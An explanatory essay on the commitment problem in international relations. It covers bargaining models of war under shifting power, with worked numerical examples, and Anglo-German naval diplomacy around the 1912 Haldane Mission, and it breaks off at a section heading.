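# The commitment problem: why a rising power cannot credibly promise future restraint

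## Promises between states that nobody enforces

In international relations, a commitment problem arises when two states would both prefer an agreement to a war, but at least one of them will later gain by breaking the agreement and nobody can enforce it. Political scientists use the idea mostly to explain wars that accompany changes in power. A state that expects to grow much stronger may want to promise a declining rival that it will not use its future strength to impose terms. The promise is credible only if the rising state will still have reason to keep it once it is stronger. If the declining state concludes that the rising state will have no such reason, it may fight while its chances are still good, even though a peaceful settlement would have left both better off.

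Inside a country, courts and police solve most problems of this kind. A bank lends money to a stranger because a judge can make the stranger pay it back. States have no such authority above them, a condition political scientists call anarchy. The term does not imply disorder, since two states can live peacefully as neighbors for a century under anarchy, but neither can take the other to a court that can force it to comply.

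### The bargaining range

The modern treatment starts with the political scientist James Fearon (1995), who asked in *Rationalist explanations for war* why rational governments ever fight, given that war costs both of them something. Whatever settlement a war ends in, the two governments could have agreed on it beforehand and saved the lives and the money. Fearon acknowledges that leaders are sometimes irrational, and that they sometimes start wars whose costs fall on other people, but he sets both possibilities aside and treats each state as a single, rational actor. This makes war harder to explain. Branislav Slantchev (2005), in *Lecture 7* of an introductory course at the University of California, San Diego, justifies the approach by arguing that if even actors like these cannot avoid war, good will and better communication will not abolish it.

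Some numbers help. Let the thing in dispute be worth 1. If R and D fight, R wins all of it with probability p = 0.6, and the war costs each side 0.1. War is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to R and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to D. R prefers any share above 0.5 to fighting. D prefers to keep anything above 0.3, so it will put up with any share for R below 0.7. Every division that gives R between 0.5 and 0.7 therefore beats war for both sides, and this set of divisions is the bargaining range. In general it runs from p minus R's costs to p plus D's costs. Its width is the sum of the two costs, so it exists whenever fighting is costly at all. (A "cost" here is relative to how much a government cares about the prize. One that cares little has high costs in this sense even if it expects few casualties.)

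Two states that both expect to profit from war can still each gain more by dividing what they dispute, so expected profit alone doesn't explain why they fight. In an example from Slantchev, two states dispute territory worth $10 billion. The first would win a war with probability 65 percent at a cost of $2 billion, and the second with probability 35 percent at a cost of $1 billion. The first can therefore expect a profit of $4.5 billion from fighting and the second $2.5 billion, for a total of $7 billion. If they divided the territory peacefully, they would have the full $10 billion and could share the $3 billion that war would have cost them.

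The result rests on three assumptions. There must be a true probability of victory, even if the two sides estimate it differently. Leaders must be neutral toward risk or averse to it, though Fearon allows that Hitler may have been an exception. The stake must also be divisible, which is the assumption people question first.

### Why states fight anyway

Fearon thinks that states can usually settle disputes over stakes that look indivisible, such as a throne, because real disputes have many dimensions and governments can pay each other in money or link one issue to another. Suppose that in the $10 billion dispute an oil well is worth $8 billion and a river $2 billion. A state that got only the river would rather fight. But if the first state takes the well and gives the second the river plus $1 billion, they end up with $7 billion and $3 billion, and both do better than they would by fighting.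 The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and Mafia families have used lotteries to allocate building contracts that they might otherwise have fought over. Fearon accepts that indivisible stakes could cause a war in principle, and that nationalism has made territory much harder to trade than it was for eighteenth-century princes, but he attributes that difficulty to domestic politics rather than to the land itself. Slantchev adds that claims of indivisibility are suspect because a government can gain by declaring a city or a province indivisible, since the other side may then give way.

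Anarchy alone also does not explain why states fight when they could settle. Kenneth Waltz argued in 1959 that wars occur because nothing prevents them. That is true, but nothing prevents states from settling either, and a settlement spares both sides the losses of war.

This leaves two answers that Fearon regards as sound. One is private information, meaning what one side knows about its own strength, costs or aims and the other cannot check. Suppose R puts its own chance of winning at 0.6 while D, which knows something R does not, puts its own at 0.7. R holds out for at least 0.5 of what is in dispute and D for at least 0.6, which together exceed the whole. Ignorance alone would not cause a war, because the two sides could share what they know, but each has an incentive to bluff about its strength or conceal it. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain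 that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had the better intelligence service and knew how far reform had improved its army. Telling the Russians this would not have helped, because they had no reason to believe a boast, and explaining the war plan would have helped them defeat it.

The other answer is the commitment problem, which can arise even when neither side has private information. Both sides may agree on who would win, what each would lose by fighting, and which settlements would be better than war, and still fail to settle because one of them would not keep to the agreement. Fearon describes three circumstances that produce this problem: an advantage to striking first, an expected change in relative power, and a stake that is itself a source of power. An example of the third is Stalin's demand in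 1939 for some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, in large part because they could not trust him to stop there once he held a stronger position, and the Winter War followed. Slantchev lists the Sudetenland, the mountainous border region that Czechoslovakia ceded to Germany in 1938, as an indivisible stake because it contained the whole Czech defence system. It seems to fit better as a source of power, since Czechoslovakia was able to give up the land but then had no means of resisting the next demand. Hitler took the rest of the country a year later.

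### Three reasons to disbelieve a pledge

A government can doubt another state's pledge of restraint for three reasons. The other state may be hiding its aims. Its aims may be modest today but change later, perhaps under another leader. Or its power may grow, so that terms it is glad to accept now become much worse than what it could get by threatening force.

Much of the older writing on mistrust between states attributes it to uncertainty about aims. In the "security dilemma", for example, one state arms for its own safety, and its neighbour arms in turn because it cannot tell whether the weapons are for defence. Fearon's commitment problem requires only the change in power. He assumes that every government knows what the others want and that these aims never change.

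The earlier numbers show how a promise can fail under those conditions. At p = 0.6, the two sides agree that R gets 0.6, which is inside the bargaining range. Later, R's chance of winning rises to 0.8, and the range becomes 0.7 to 0.9. R can now expect 0.7 from a war, so its old share of 0.6 no longer satisfies it, and D would concede up to 0.9 to avoid fighting. R will ask for more and get it, even though it has neither lied nor become greedier. D could have done this calculation on the day of the agreement, and R could not have refuted it. Whether D then attacks depends on how large the shift is compared with the costs of war, and working that out requires a model with more than one period.

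The commitment problem can matter even if the declining state, D, does not expect an invasion, because D fears the peace it will have to accept later. Fearon illustrates this with the Gulf War of 1991. If Iraq had kept Kuwait and gone on to take Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have controlled a great deal of oil. One could predict higher prices from the reduced competition among sellers without any theory of what Saddam Hussein wanted.

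Distinguishing the three grounds for doubt is useful because they call for different remedies. If D suspects that R has hidden plans, R can offer evidence, for example by opening its archives and letting D interview its generals. Such evidence won't help if D is worried about R's growing power, because D already accepts that R is honest about its intentions. In that case, only something that alters the shift in power or leaves R worse off if it breaks its promise would help.

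In practice, governments do not keep the three apart. Fearon concedes that uncertainty about motives matters a good deal and can make a commitment problem worse. In *Preventive War*, the political scientist Jack Levy goes further and lists the rival's expected intentions among the factors that affect how likely a declining state is to attack. This doesn't quite fit the strict version of the argument, in which any state that gains power will exploit it. If declining states do distinguish between rising states they fear and rising states they can tolerate, the change in power only partly explains their decisions.

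### Preventive and preemptive war

A state starts a preventive war to avoid being weaker later. It starts a preemptive war to strike first, because it believes an attack is imminent. The motives are close to opposite, though newspapers and politicians often use the words interchangeably. According to Levy, preemptors do not want a war but think they have no choice, whereas preventers want one in the short run because they expect worse odds if it comes later. Israel's 1981 air strike on an Iraqi nuclear reactor was preventive, since Iraq was not about to attack and Israel wanted to stop it from acquiring nuclear weapons.

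Fearon treats preemptive and preventive war as commitment problems, and compares the preemptive kind to two gunslingers with no sheriff to restrain them. Each would rather live in peace than face the other in a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose state R wins with probability 0.75 if it strikes first and only 0.45 if state D does. If war costs each side 0.1, R needs a share of at least 0.65 to refrain from attacking, but D will refrain only if R's share is 0.55 or less, so no division satisfies both. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have ever been large enough to rule out a peaceful division on their own. He thinks it more plausible that they shrink the bargaining range and so make other causes of war more likely to lead to fighting. Preventive motives seem to him more common and more important.

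It is hard to establish how common preventive wars are, partly because of the label. Levy dislikes the phrase "preventive war" because it builds the cause into the description. He would reserve it for wars in which the preventive motive was the main cause, and he knows of no war for which that motive was sufficient. The war of 1904 shows the difficulty because it can be both an example of private information, as described above, and a case with a preventive motive, as Levy classifies it. Japan was watching Russia complete the trans-Siberian railway, enlarge its Far Eastern fleet and fortify Port Arthur.

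Shifts in power do not always lead to war, and a theory that predicted war every time would be wrong. Britain did not attack the United States when it was overtaken at the end of the nineteenth century. The United States did not use force to stop the Soviet Union, and later China, from acquiring nuclear weapons. Preventive war brings heavy losses and risks of its own, and Bismarck compared it to suicide for fear of death.

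### The idea before 1995, and why it has returned

The idea that one state's growth can frighten another into war is at least as old as Thucydides. His *History of the Peloponnesian War* (Richard Crawley's translation, 1914) says the real cause of the war between Athens and Sparta was the growth of Athenian power and the alarm it inspired in Sparta, which "made war inevitable". The Greek may be weaker than that. An essay on Thucydides from History & Policy gives "compelled the Spartans to war" as the more literal translation, and Noonan (1992), in *Thucydides 1.23.6*, reads the sentence as saying that the fear compelled both sides and their allies. The wording matters because the political scientist Graham Allison has built a general rule on it, the "Thucydides Trap", which holds that war is more likely than not when a rising power confronts an established one. The History & Policy essay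 objects that Thucydides follows the sentence with a long account of particular decisions, personalities and accidents.

Thucydides's account only partly supports the commitment problem as an explanation for the Peloponnesian War. He writes that Sparta stayed inactive for most of the fifty years in which Athens grew, and went to war once Athens was encroaching on Sparta's own alliance. So the Spartans were reacting to what Athens had already done as well as to what it might do later.

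A. J. P. Taylor wrote in 1954 that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, not as a war of conquest. E. H. Carr held a similar view of the most serious wars. Taylor's claim about every war is hard to defend under Levy's stricter definition of preventive war, though fear of decline may have played some part in each.

These accounts do not explain why the two sides failed to make a deal. A rising state has a strong incentive to avoid war while it is weak, so it should keep offering concessions until its rival prefers peace. Stephen Van Evera discussed credible promises at some length in his 1984 doctoral thesis, and Jack Snyder and Levy raised the question in print soon afterwards. Fearon credits all three. He went on to show that an expected shift in power does not explain a war unless the rising state is also unable to bind itself to future restraint.

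Artificial intelligence has renewed interest in this question. Some people who work on AI policy expect that one state could use advanced AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on every rival at little risk and to keep that position. Others dispute that any lead in AI would be so large or last so long. Suppose the first group is right, and R comes to have a 0.95 probability of winning any war, with losses from fighting worth 0.02. R could then expect 0.93 from fighting. To keep an old promise to take only 0.6, R would have to give up at least 0.33 of everything in dispute, and nobody could force it to. By this arithmetic, a promise of restraint becomes less believable as the lead grows. The arithmetic leaves out other possible consequences of breaking the promise, such as a fight with R's own legislature or the loss of its allies.

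## The bargaining model of a state that expects to be stronger

The simplest model of a power shift has two periods, today and tomorrow. In each, R and D have a stake worth 1 to divide. R's chance of winning a war is p1 today and will be p2 tomorrow. A war reduces R's payoff by cR and D's by cD, and the winner takes the stake in every remaining period. The two sides can divide today's stake however they like, but nothing they say today binds either of them tomorrow.

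It is easiest to start with tomorrow. R will then expect p2 − cR from a war, so it won't settle for less, and the most it will leave D is 1 − p2 + cR. Today R can be as accommodating as possible and let D keep everything. D's best peaceful outcome is therefore 1 today plus 1 − p2 + cR tomorrow. If D attacks today, it wins both stakes with probability 1 − p1, which is worth 2(1 − p1) − cD. Comparing the two, D does better by attacking when

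p2 − 2p1 > cR + cD.

Suppose that p1, R's chance of winning a war today, is 0.2 and that war costs each side 0.1. D can expect 2 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 1.5 from attacking today. If R's chance will rise to 0.7, D can get at most 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 by waiting, so it attacks. If R's chance will rise only to 0.5, D can get as much as 1.6 by waiting, and peace is possible. D attacks whenever R's chance will rise above 0.6.

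The war in the first case is wasteful because the two sides together end up with 1.8 out of a possible 2. R expects only 2 × 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.3 from it. Both would prefer a deal in which D keeps all of today's stake and 0.6 of tomorrow's, which gives D 1.6 and R 0.4. R would sign this today, but both sides know that tomorrow R could expect 0.6 from fighting and would have no reason to accept 0.4.

In the second case, peace is possible but not assured. Tomorrow both sides will prefer any share for R between 0.4 and 0.6 to war, but D will wait only if it expects R to take 0.5 or less. If R can make a final demand that D must accept or fight over, R will demand 0.6. D would then get only 1.4 by waiting, so it attacks today. The inequality therefore identifies the shifts for which no promise that R would keep could persuade D to wait. For smaller shifts, the outcome depends on how the two sides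 will divide what they save by not fighting.

### Fearon's model

A two-period model makes it look easier for R to buy D off than it usually is, because R hands over half of the total by giving up today's stake. Fearon's model has no last period. In each period R makes a demand, and D either accepts it or fights. The winner of a war decides how to divide the stake in all later periods. Both sides care somewhat less about the future, so a payoff next period is worth a fraction δ of the same payoff now. If δ is 0.9, the whole stream of stakes (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on) is worth 1/(1 − δ), or 10. R's chance of winning a war rises from p1 to p2 after the first period and then stays there.

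Once the shift has happened, D can expect (1 − p2)/(1 − δ) − cD from a war. R will push its demand up to the point where D is only just willing to accept, which means taking a share of

x = p2 + cD(1 − δ)

in every period from then on. The best R can do for D beforehand is to demand nothing in the first period. By waiting, D therefore gets at most 1 + δ(1 − x)/(1 − δ). By attacking at once it gets (1 − p1)/(1 − δ) − cD. If one multiplies both expressions by (1 − δ), substitutes for x and cancels, D attacks when

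δp2 − p1 > cD(1 − δ)².

This condition is easy to meet. If δ is 0.9, p1 is 0.3 and cD is 1, which is a tenth of the total stake, D attacks when p2 is above about 0.344. A rise of less than five percentage points in R's chance of winning is therefore enough for D to start a war that it has a 30 percent chance of losing.

R makes all the demands, so after the shift it takes so much that D is no better off than if it had fought. D in effect bears the cost of a war whether or not one occurs, so it might as well fight while its odds are good. Its only reason to wait is the one period of generous treatment it would get. As δ approaches 1, that period becomes negligible next to the future, and D attacks in response to any rise in R's power. Taken literally, this version of the model predicts far too many wars, because real states often tolerate gradual changes in relative power.

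The threshold for attacking is much higher if D can expect better treatment. Suppose that war also costs R 1, and that after the shift R takes only what it could have got by fighting. With the other numbers unchanged, D attacks only if p2 is above about 0.544, rather than 0.344. Most of this difference comes from how R bargains after the shift, which neither side can guarantee in advance. A declining state that expects its rival to press every advantage has much more reason to fight than one that expects to keep some of the savings from peace.

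Fearon's condition holds only if D's payoff from a later war would not be negative, which in the example means p2 must be at most 0.9. Above 0.9, D would concede the whole stake to R rather than fight, so a further rise in R's power could not make D any worse off. D would then be comparing one period's stake, worth 1, with an immediate war worth 6.

D also has a commitment problem. If it could commit to fighting in the second period instead of giving in to larger demands, R would gain no bargaining power from the shift in power, and D would have no need to attack in the first period. But R knows that when the second period arrives, D will prefer a poor settlement to a war it will probably lose.

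R may also want to limit its own growth to avoid being attacked while it is weak. Under the old European practice of "compensation", a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too, which Fearon interprets as a way of doing this. A treaty can also limit growth by setting future strength directly, as the naval powers did at Washington in 1922. The model assumes that the shift in power happens on its own and that both sides can foresee it. But some shifts result from a government's decision, which it may be able to conceal, and this problem arose over Iraq in 2003.

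### Powell's general condition

In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell argued that his field had relied too heavily on private information to explain war. If private information were the only cause, wars should become less likely as the two sides learn about each other. But in the 1930s, war became more likely as Britain learned what Hitler wanted. In 1938, British officials were unsure whether he would stop at Austria and the Sudetenland. They grew more and more certain of his aims after he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, and they fought because they were unwilling to give him what he wanted. Long civil wars are also hard to explain by private information. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, seventy lasted at least five years, by which time the fighters usually know each other's strength quite well.

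Powell's alternative is a condition that covers several kinds of commitment problem at once. Let B be the value of the whole stream of stakes. Let MR(t) be what R could secure for itself by fighting in period t, and MD(t) what D could secure. R will never accept a future worth less than MR(t+1), so the most it can credibly offer D in period t is all of the current stake plus the discounted value of B − MR(t+1). If D can get more than this by fighting, it fights. Rearranged, the condition is

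δMR(t+1) − MR(t) > B − [MR(t) + MD(t)].

The left side is the increase, over one period, in what R can get by force. The right side is the total to be divided minus what the two sides could get by fighting, which is the amount a war would destroy. War follows when D's prospects worsen in one period by more than a war would destroy.

In a simple case of Powell's test, war destroys a fraction d of the stakes, both sides are very patient, and R's chance of winning rises by Δ in one period. D fights when Δ(1 − d) is greater than d. If war destroys a fifth of the stakes, for example, D fights only if R's chance rises by more than 0.25. This test is much stricter than Fearon's because Powell allows D the best terms that R could credibly offer. If a shift passes it, war follows however the two sides bargain.

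Powell fits preemptive war into the same framework by treating the decision to wait as a power shift. In the earlier example of a first-strike advantage, R wins with probability 0.45 if D strikes first and 0.75 if R does. If D waits, R can strike first, which raises R's chance of winning by 0.30. If war destroys a fifth of the stakes, that shift is worth 0.30 × 0.8 = 0.24, which is more than the 0.2 that war destroys, so D attacks. Both sides would still prefer some divisions to a war, but neither can trust the other not to strike first. Powell makes a similar argument about indivisible stakes. Two claimants to a throne might both prefer drawing lots to fighting, but the one who loses the draw has no reason to respect the result.

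When the two states bargain over a source of power, such as a strategic strip of territory, each concession weakens D and so leads to another. Fearon showed in a later model that D still never fights if power changes smoothly with territory. R takes one slice after another, each just small enough that D would rather give it up than fight. War requires a sudden shift in power, for example when a mountain pass changes hands and R's chance of winning jumps.

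In Fearon's version, even a tiny jump in power is enough to cause war if the two sides are patient. Powell points out that this result depends on Fearon's assumption that war has a fixed cost, which becomes negligible relative to a very long stream of benefits. If war instead destroys a fraction d of the stream, the jump has to be at least d/(1 − d). That is again 0.25 when d is a fifth, and Powell doubts that many pieces of territory matter so much. The Sudetenland perhaps did, but the islands that Stalin demanded from Finland are a less convincing case on their own.

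Powell also describes how war can start without a power shift. Arms cost money every year, and a state may decide that fighting a war is better than paying to deter its rival forever. Suppose R and D are evenly matched, divide the stake equally, and must each spend 0.15 of it per period to deter an attack. Peace is then worth 0.35 per period to each. A war that destroys a fifth of the stake but frees the winner from the need to arm is worth more, at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Arms spending also reduces the value of a restraint pledge. If D accepts R's promise but still has to arm in case R breaks it, D must subtract that spending from whatever R has promised.

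### Slow shifts

Powell stresses large, rapid shifts in power, but the political scientist Colin Krainin has since shown that slow shifts can also cause war if they persist.

Suppose a war destroys a fifth of the stakes, R's chance of winning rises from 0.3 to 0.7 over ten years, by 0.04 a year, and both sides value next year at 99 percent of this year. Each year's change is far below the 0.25 that the one-period test requires, but D still does better by attacking at the start. If it attacks then, it can expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of the total value of the dispute. If it waits, R can give it at most everything for ten years, which is about 0.10 of the total. After that, R will insist on at least 0.56 of what remains, because it could get that much by fighting. This leaves D at most 0.44 of the remainder, or about 0.40 of the original total, so D gets no more than 0.50 by keeping the peace throughout.

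In this example, the outcome depends on how far R will eventually rise and how much D cares about the distant future. If D valued next year at only 90 percent of this year, ten years in which R conceded everything would be worth about 0.65 of the total to D and could easily keep it at peace. A rising state therefore gains little from growing slowly if its rival cares a lot about the distant future, and gains more if the rival has some reason to believe that the growth will stop.

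### How much can a leader credibly leave its rival?

In all of these models, the largest share that R can credibly leave D is 1 − p + cR. Suppose that R has promised D half of the stake, and that R's losses from fighting, cR, shrink as its lead grows.

| R's chance of winning | R's cost of war | What R can get by fighting | Largest share R can credibly leave D | What R gains by breaking a promise of one half |
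|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.43 |

R gains nothing by breaking the promise if its lead is modest, but nearly half of everything in dispute if its lead is overwhelming. Most of this change comes from R's better odds of winning. Even if R's cost of war had stayed at 0.10 while its chance of winning rose to 0.95, R could have credibly promised to leave D only 0.15.

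The assumption that a bigger lead reduces the stronger state's losses in a war will not always hold. A rival with a few nuclear weapons might lose any war and still make it ruinous for the winner. R's promise loses its credibility when R can win with small losses. But if R has a 0.95 chance of winning and would lose the equivalent of half the stake in the fighting, the largest share it can credibly promise is 0.55, and the promise stands.

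An offer's credibility is different from its generosity. If a state that is almost certain to win promised its rival 5 percent, the rival would believe the promise but take no comfort from it. A promise of 40 percent would give the rival many times what it could get by fighting, but it would be hard to believe. A state may well become more willing to make generous offers as its lead grows, because it can make concessions that a weaker state would fear to make, and it may want its rivals' cooperation more than it wants more territory. A dominant state's past generous promises are evidence of this willingness, but whether they were credible depends on what the state would have lost by breaking them.

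R's promise of one half in the last row of the table would be believable only if R would lose at least 0.43 by breaking it. Deliberately creating such a penalty for oneself is called tying hands.

### Ikenberry's argument that dominant states can bind themselves

The best-known argument that a very strong state can bind itself comes from the political scientist John Ikenberry. *After Victory* (Ikenberry 2000) examines what the winners of great wars did with their sudden surplus of power. A winner can dominate the other states, abandon them, or try to build an order they will accept. To build such an order, it has to persuade weaker states that it will neither dominate nor abandon them. Ikenberry thinks it can do so by placing its power inside institutions, such as alliances with shared rules. These limit what a state can do with a temporary advantage, much as a constitution limits what a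 party can do after winning an election.

He argues that a larger lead makes a bargain easier to reach. The leading state has more to trade, because it can give up some freedom of action now in return for arrangements that favor it for decades. Weaker states have more to fear, so they want the bargain more. He adds that democracies can bind themselves more firmly than other states, partly because foreigners can see how democracies make decisions and have ways to influence those decisions.

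Much of Ikenberry's argument explains why a dominant state would want to offer restraint and why others would want to accept it, so it contradicts the table less than it first appears to. Whether the leader will keep the bargain depends on whether the institutions really make breaking it harmful to the leader. In his account, the leader gives up some power early because it is "sitting on a declining power base" and wants rules that will protect it once it is weaker. A state that expects its lead to grow, or to last indefinitely, has no such reason, which limits how far the argument extends. R in the bargaining models is in this position, as is any state that really did gain a decisive strategic advantage.

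Ikenberry's historical evidence consists mainly of three settlements. In 1815 Britain led, but a proposed general guarantee of security failed, in his view mostly because non-democratic governments could not make binding commitments. He thinks a bargain was achievable in 1919, and he blames its failure on Woodrow Wilson's stubbornness and a series of missed opportunities. In 1945 the United States had a far larger lead than the leading state had in 1815 or 1919, and it built the United Nations, NATO and the Bretton Woods economic institutions. The pattern fits his theory, but the 1945 settlement combined the largest lead with democratic partners, which makes it hard to tell which of the two mattered. The Soviet threat also gave the Western allies a reason to stay together whatever they thought of American promises. Ikenberry acknowledges this, and he relies heavily on the fact that the allies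 did not turn against the United States after the Soviet Union collapsed.

Randall Schweller offered a simpler explanation in *The Problem of International Order Revisited* (2001), arguing that the allies stayed because they had no reason to fear the United States, whose aims toward them were benign. He also thought the idea of binding a dominant state incoherent, because an institution that serves as the leader's instrument can bind only the weak, while one independent of the leader lacks the strength to bind it. This dilemma is a little too neat, because an institution might make a breach more damaging to the leader without being able to prevent one, though the damage would have to be large. Glaser (2019), in *A Flawed Framework*, makes the related objection that a powerful state cannot effectively limit its own use of force when enough is at stake.

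Jervis, Nau and Schweller continued the argument in an exchange of letters, *Institutionalized Disagreement* (2002). Robert Jervis conceded that institutions are too weak to stop a major power whose leaders have decided to break the rules. He thought they matter earlier, by shaping what leaders want and what tools they have when a crisis arrives. Between the world wars, for example, the British, German and American armed forces disliked chemical weapons and neglected them, which made the weapons much less attractive to their governments once the Second World War began. Jervis also thought that NATO met enough of West Germany's needs for security and status to help keep it from acquiring nuclear weapons. He was less hopeful about the United States, which is powerful and insulated enough to resist much of this influence.

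Ikenberry revisited his argument in *Reflections on After Victory* (2019), after the Iraq War, the rise of China and what he called the Trump administration's "radical assault" on the postwar order. That assault is awkward for the idea of self-binding because it came from the government of the state that had supposedly bound itself.

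## The Haldane Mission of 1912 and the Anglo-German naval talks

In February 1912 the British government sent its war minister, Richard Haldane, to Berlin to find out whether Britain and Germany could stop competing to build battleships. Britain wanted Germany to promise to build fewer ships, and Germany wanted Britain to promise to stay neutral if Germany fought a war on the continent. They exchanged drafts until the spring but agreed on neither promise. Germany was the rising state, with the strongest army in Europe and a fleet it had been enlarging since 1898. Britain feared decline, although it was still well ahead at sea.

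### A fleet fixed by law

The German fleet grew under a series of Navy Laws. The first, in 1898, provided for nineteen battleships and the automatic replacement of each after 25 years. The second, in 1900, doubled the number to thirty-eight. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the Imperial Naval Office, wrote both laws. According to Dirk Bönker's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015), an entry in the First World War encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, Tirpitz believed that with two large warships for every three British ones, Germany would have a real chance in a defensive war in the North Sea, and Britain would have to accept Germany as an equal world power. He wanted the ships mainly for the leverage they would give Germany.

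In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so much stronger than its predecessors that both navies began to measure their strength in ships of the new type. An amendment to Germany's naval law that year set a rate of three large ships a year, and another in 1908 raised it to four for the next four years. The British public became alarmed in 1909, partly because of reports that Germany was secretly building faster than its law allowed. One such report arose because a shipyard in Danzig had asked for an early contract to avoid laying off workers, but the British government still ordered eight dreadnoughts.

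By Maurer's (2014) count, Britain launched 29 capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers) between 1908 and 1912, and Germany launched 17. Germany's naval budget nearly doubled in that time, while Britain's rose by over 40 percent. Germany's launches still came to only 59 percent of Britain's, less than the two-thirds that Tirpitz wanted.

Fixing the naval programme by law made a promise of restraint harder to give. Once the Reichstag, the German parliament, had passed a Navy Law, it could not easily refuse the ships one year at a time, and Tirpitz valued this. Tirpitz (1920), in *England and the German Fleet*, recalled with satisfaction that in 1908 the Liberals voted for the first time both for the ships and for "the principle of a legal commitment". The law committed the government to expanding the fleet. A chancellor who wanted to offer Britain fewer ships would have had to win over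 the Kaiser, Tirpitz and a majority of the Reichstag. Langhorne (1971), in *The Naval Question in Anglo-German Relations, 1912–1914*, quotes a November 1913 report by the British naval attaché in Berlin that going back on the fleet's size or completion date was "practically a constitutional impossibility".

The attaché's phrase is too strong, because the Reichstag amended the law three times between 1906 and 1912, each time to strengthen the fleet. A foreign government could therefore reasonably treat the law as a minimum. Without those amendments, a fixed programme might have been reassuring, since anyone could read in it how many ships Germany meant to have by 1920.

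Earlier talks had gone badly. When King Edward VII visited his nephew, Kaiser Wilhelm II, in August 1908, he brought a paper on British worries about the German fleet but did not raise the subject for fear of spoiling the mood. The British diplomat Charles Hardinge did raise it, and the Kaiser told him sharply that Britain had no reason for concern. Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, who became chancellor in 1909, was more willing to bargain. His government would slow naval construction temporarily but wanted a political agreement first, and the two sides also discussed exchanging information about their navies. In July 1911 Germany sent a warship to Agadir in Morocco to pressure France, and the crisis that followed ended the discussions.

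### Haldane in Berlin

Two businessmen started the next attempt. Albert Ballin ran the Hamburg-America shipping line and knew the Kaiser well, and Ernest Cassel was a German-born banker in London. According to an article from the International Churchill Society (2015), Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the navy, and David Lloyd George, the finance minister, proposed sending Cassel to Berlin. Cassel arrived on 29 January 1912 with a short memorandum. Germany was to recognise British naval superiority and not increase its existing programme, and if possible to reduce it. In return Britain would help Germany acquire colonies and would welcome mutual assurances against aggressive alliances. Cassel came home with a friendly letter from the Kaiser and a statement of German naval policy.

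Haldane followed on 8 February, officially on university business and without authority to sign anything. He met Bethmann Hollweg at the British embassy and told him that Britain had no secret military treaties, but that Germany must not count on British neutrality if France were attacked, because German control of the French Channel ports would endanger Britain. He added that Britain had treaty obligations to Belgium and would lay down two ships for every one Germany added. Bethmann Hollweg took this calmly and replied that his admirals and generals were "pretty difficult".

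The next day Haldane had lunch with the Kaiser and then spent nearly three hours with him and Tirpitz. Tirpitz defended his new shipbuilding programme and wanted Britain to limit its own. Haldane said that an agreement would be "bones without flesh" if Germany began it by ordering more ships. Since they could not agree on a ratio between the fleets, they decided to leave shipbuilding out of the treaty. After the two countries had signed a political agreement, the Kaiser would announce that because of it Germany would build the new ships more slowly. Germany's promise to slow its shipbuilding would have rested only on this statement, while Britain would have been bound by a written treaty.

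The Kaiser also gave Haldane a copy of the draft law, which he put in his pocket and took home unread. The Admiralty studied it, and Churchill (1923), in *The World Crisis, 1911-1915*, printed the report that he gave the Cabinet on 14 February. Its main figures were these:

| | Existing arrangements | New law |
|---|---|---|
| Battleships in the active fleet | 17 | 25 |
| Battle cruisers in the active fleet | 4 | 12 |
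| Small cruisers in the active fleet | 12 | 18 |
| Destroyers with full permanent crews | half | all or nearly all |
| Officers and men | 86,500 in 1917 | 101,500 in 1920 |

The law also provided for three extra battleships over six years, and Churchill inferred from the number of new officers that Germany planned 50 to 60 more submarines. In July, he told the House of Commons that the law's main feature was the larger force of ships of all classes ready in every season (The Spectator, 1912). This included a third squadron of eight battleships, which Germany would keep fully manned all year.

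Before the new law, much of the German fleet had stood down each winter. Now about four-fifths of it would always be ready for war. Churchill calculated that Germany would have 25 battleships available in any season, and perhaps 29, while Britain had 22 fully manned in home waters. British leaders had feared a surprise attack on their scattered ships during the Agadir crisis, so this readiness alarmed them more than the three additional battleships that had taken up most of the conversation in Berlin.

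### The neutrality formulas

Bethmann Hollweg gave Haldane a draft treaty at their last meeting, on 10 February. Under its terms, neither country would join a combination directed against the other. If either became "entangled" in a war, the other would observe at least a benevolent neutrality and try to keep the war from spreading. The draft did not distinguish a war that Germany had started from one that it had not. An exception for existing agreements might have covered Belgium, but Britain had no treaty obliging it to defend France.

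Haldane told him that Britain would not accept this, and the two men redrafted it so that each country promised only not to make an unprovoked attack on the other and not to join anyone else in aggression against it. Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, kept to the same idea in the formula he offered in March. Britain would make "no unprovoked attack upon Germany" and would pursue no aggressive policy towards it. Grey also stated in the formula that none of Britain's agreements involved aggression against Germany and that Britain would not enter one for that purpose. Haldane and another minister, Lewis Harcourt, wanted to include the word "neutrality", but Grey resisted.

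The German government asked for an additional clause committing Britain to at least benevolent neutrality "should war be forced upon Germany". This was milder than the February draft, because it no longer covered a war that Germany openly began. But Germany would presumably have decided for itself whether a war had been forced on it. Churchill gave the example of a quarrel between Austria and Russia that drew in Germany and then France. Under the clause, Britain might have had to stay out of such a war.

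On 18 March Bethmann Hollweg telegraphed his ambassador in London that the formula the British Cabinet had just approved was "worthless to our purpose". Langhorne considers it a real concession and the closest the Cabinet ever came to neutrality. But a promise not to attack Germany gave up very little, because few people in the Cabinet wanted to do so. Bethmann Hollweg wanted to know what Britain would do if Germany fought France and Russia, and Grey's text left Britain free to join them.

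It isn't clear what Germany would have given up for the clause it wanted. On 12 March the German ambassador, Paul Metternich, suggested that his government could withdraw the new Navy Law in return for a suitable formula. According to *The World Crisis, 1911-1915*, Germany would at most have modified the law. The Reichstag had passed the law by the summer.

### What each promise was worth

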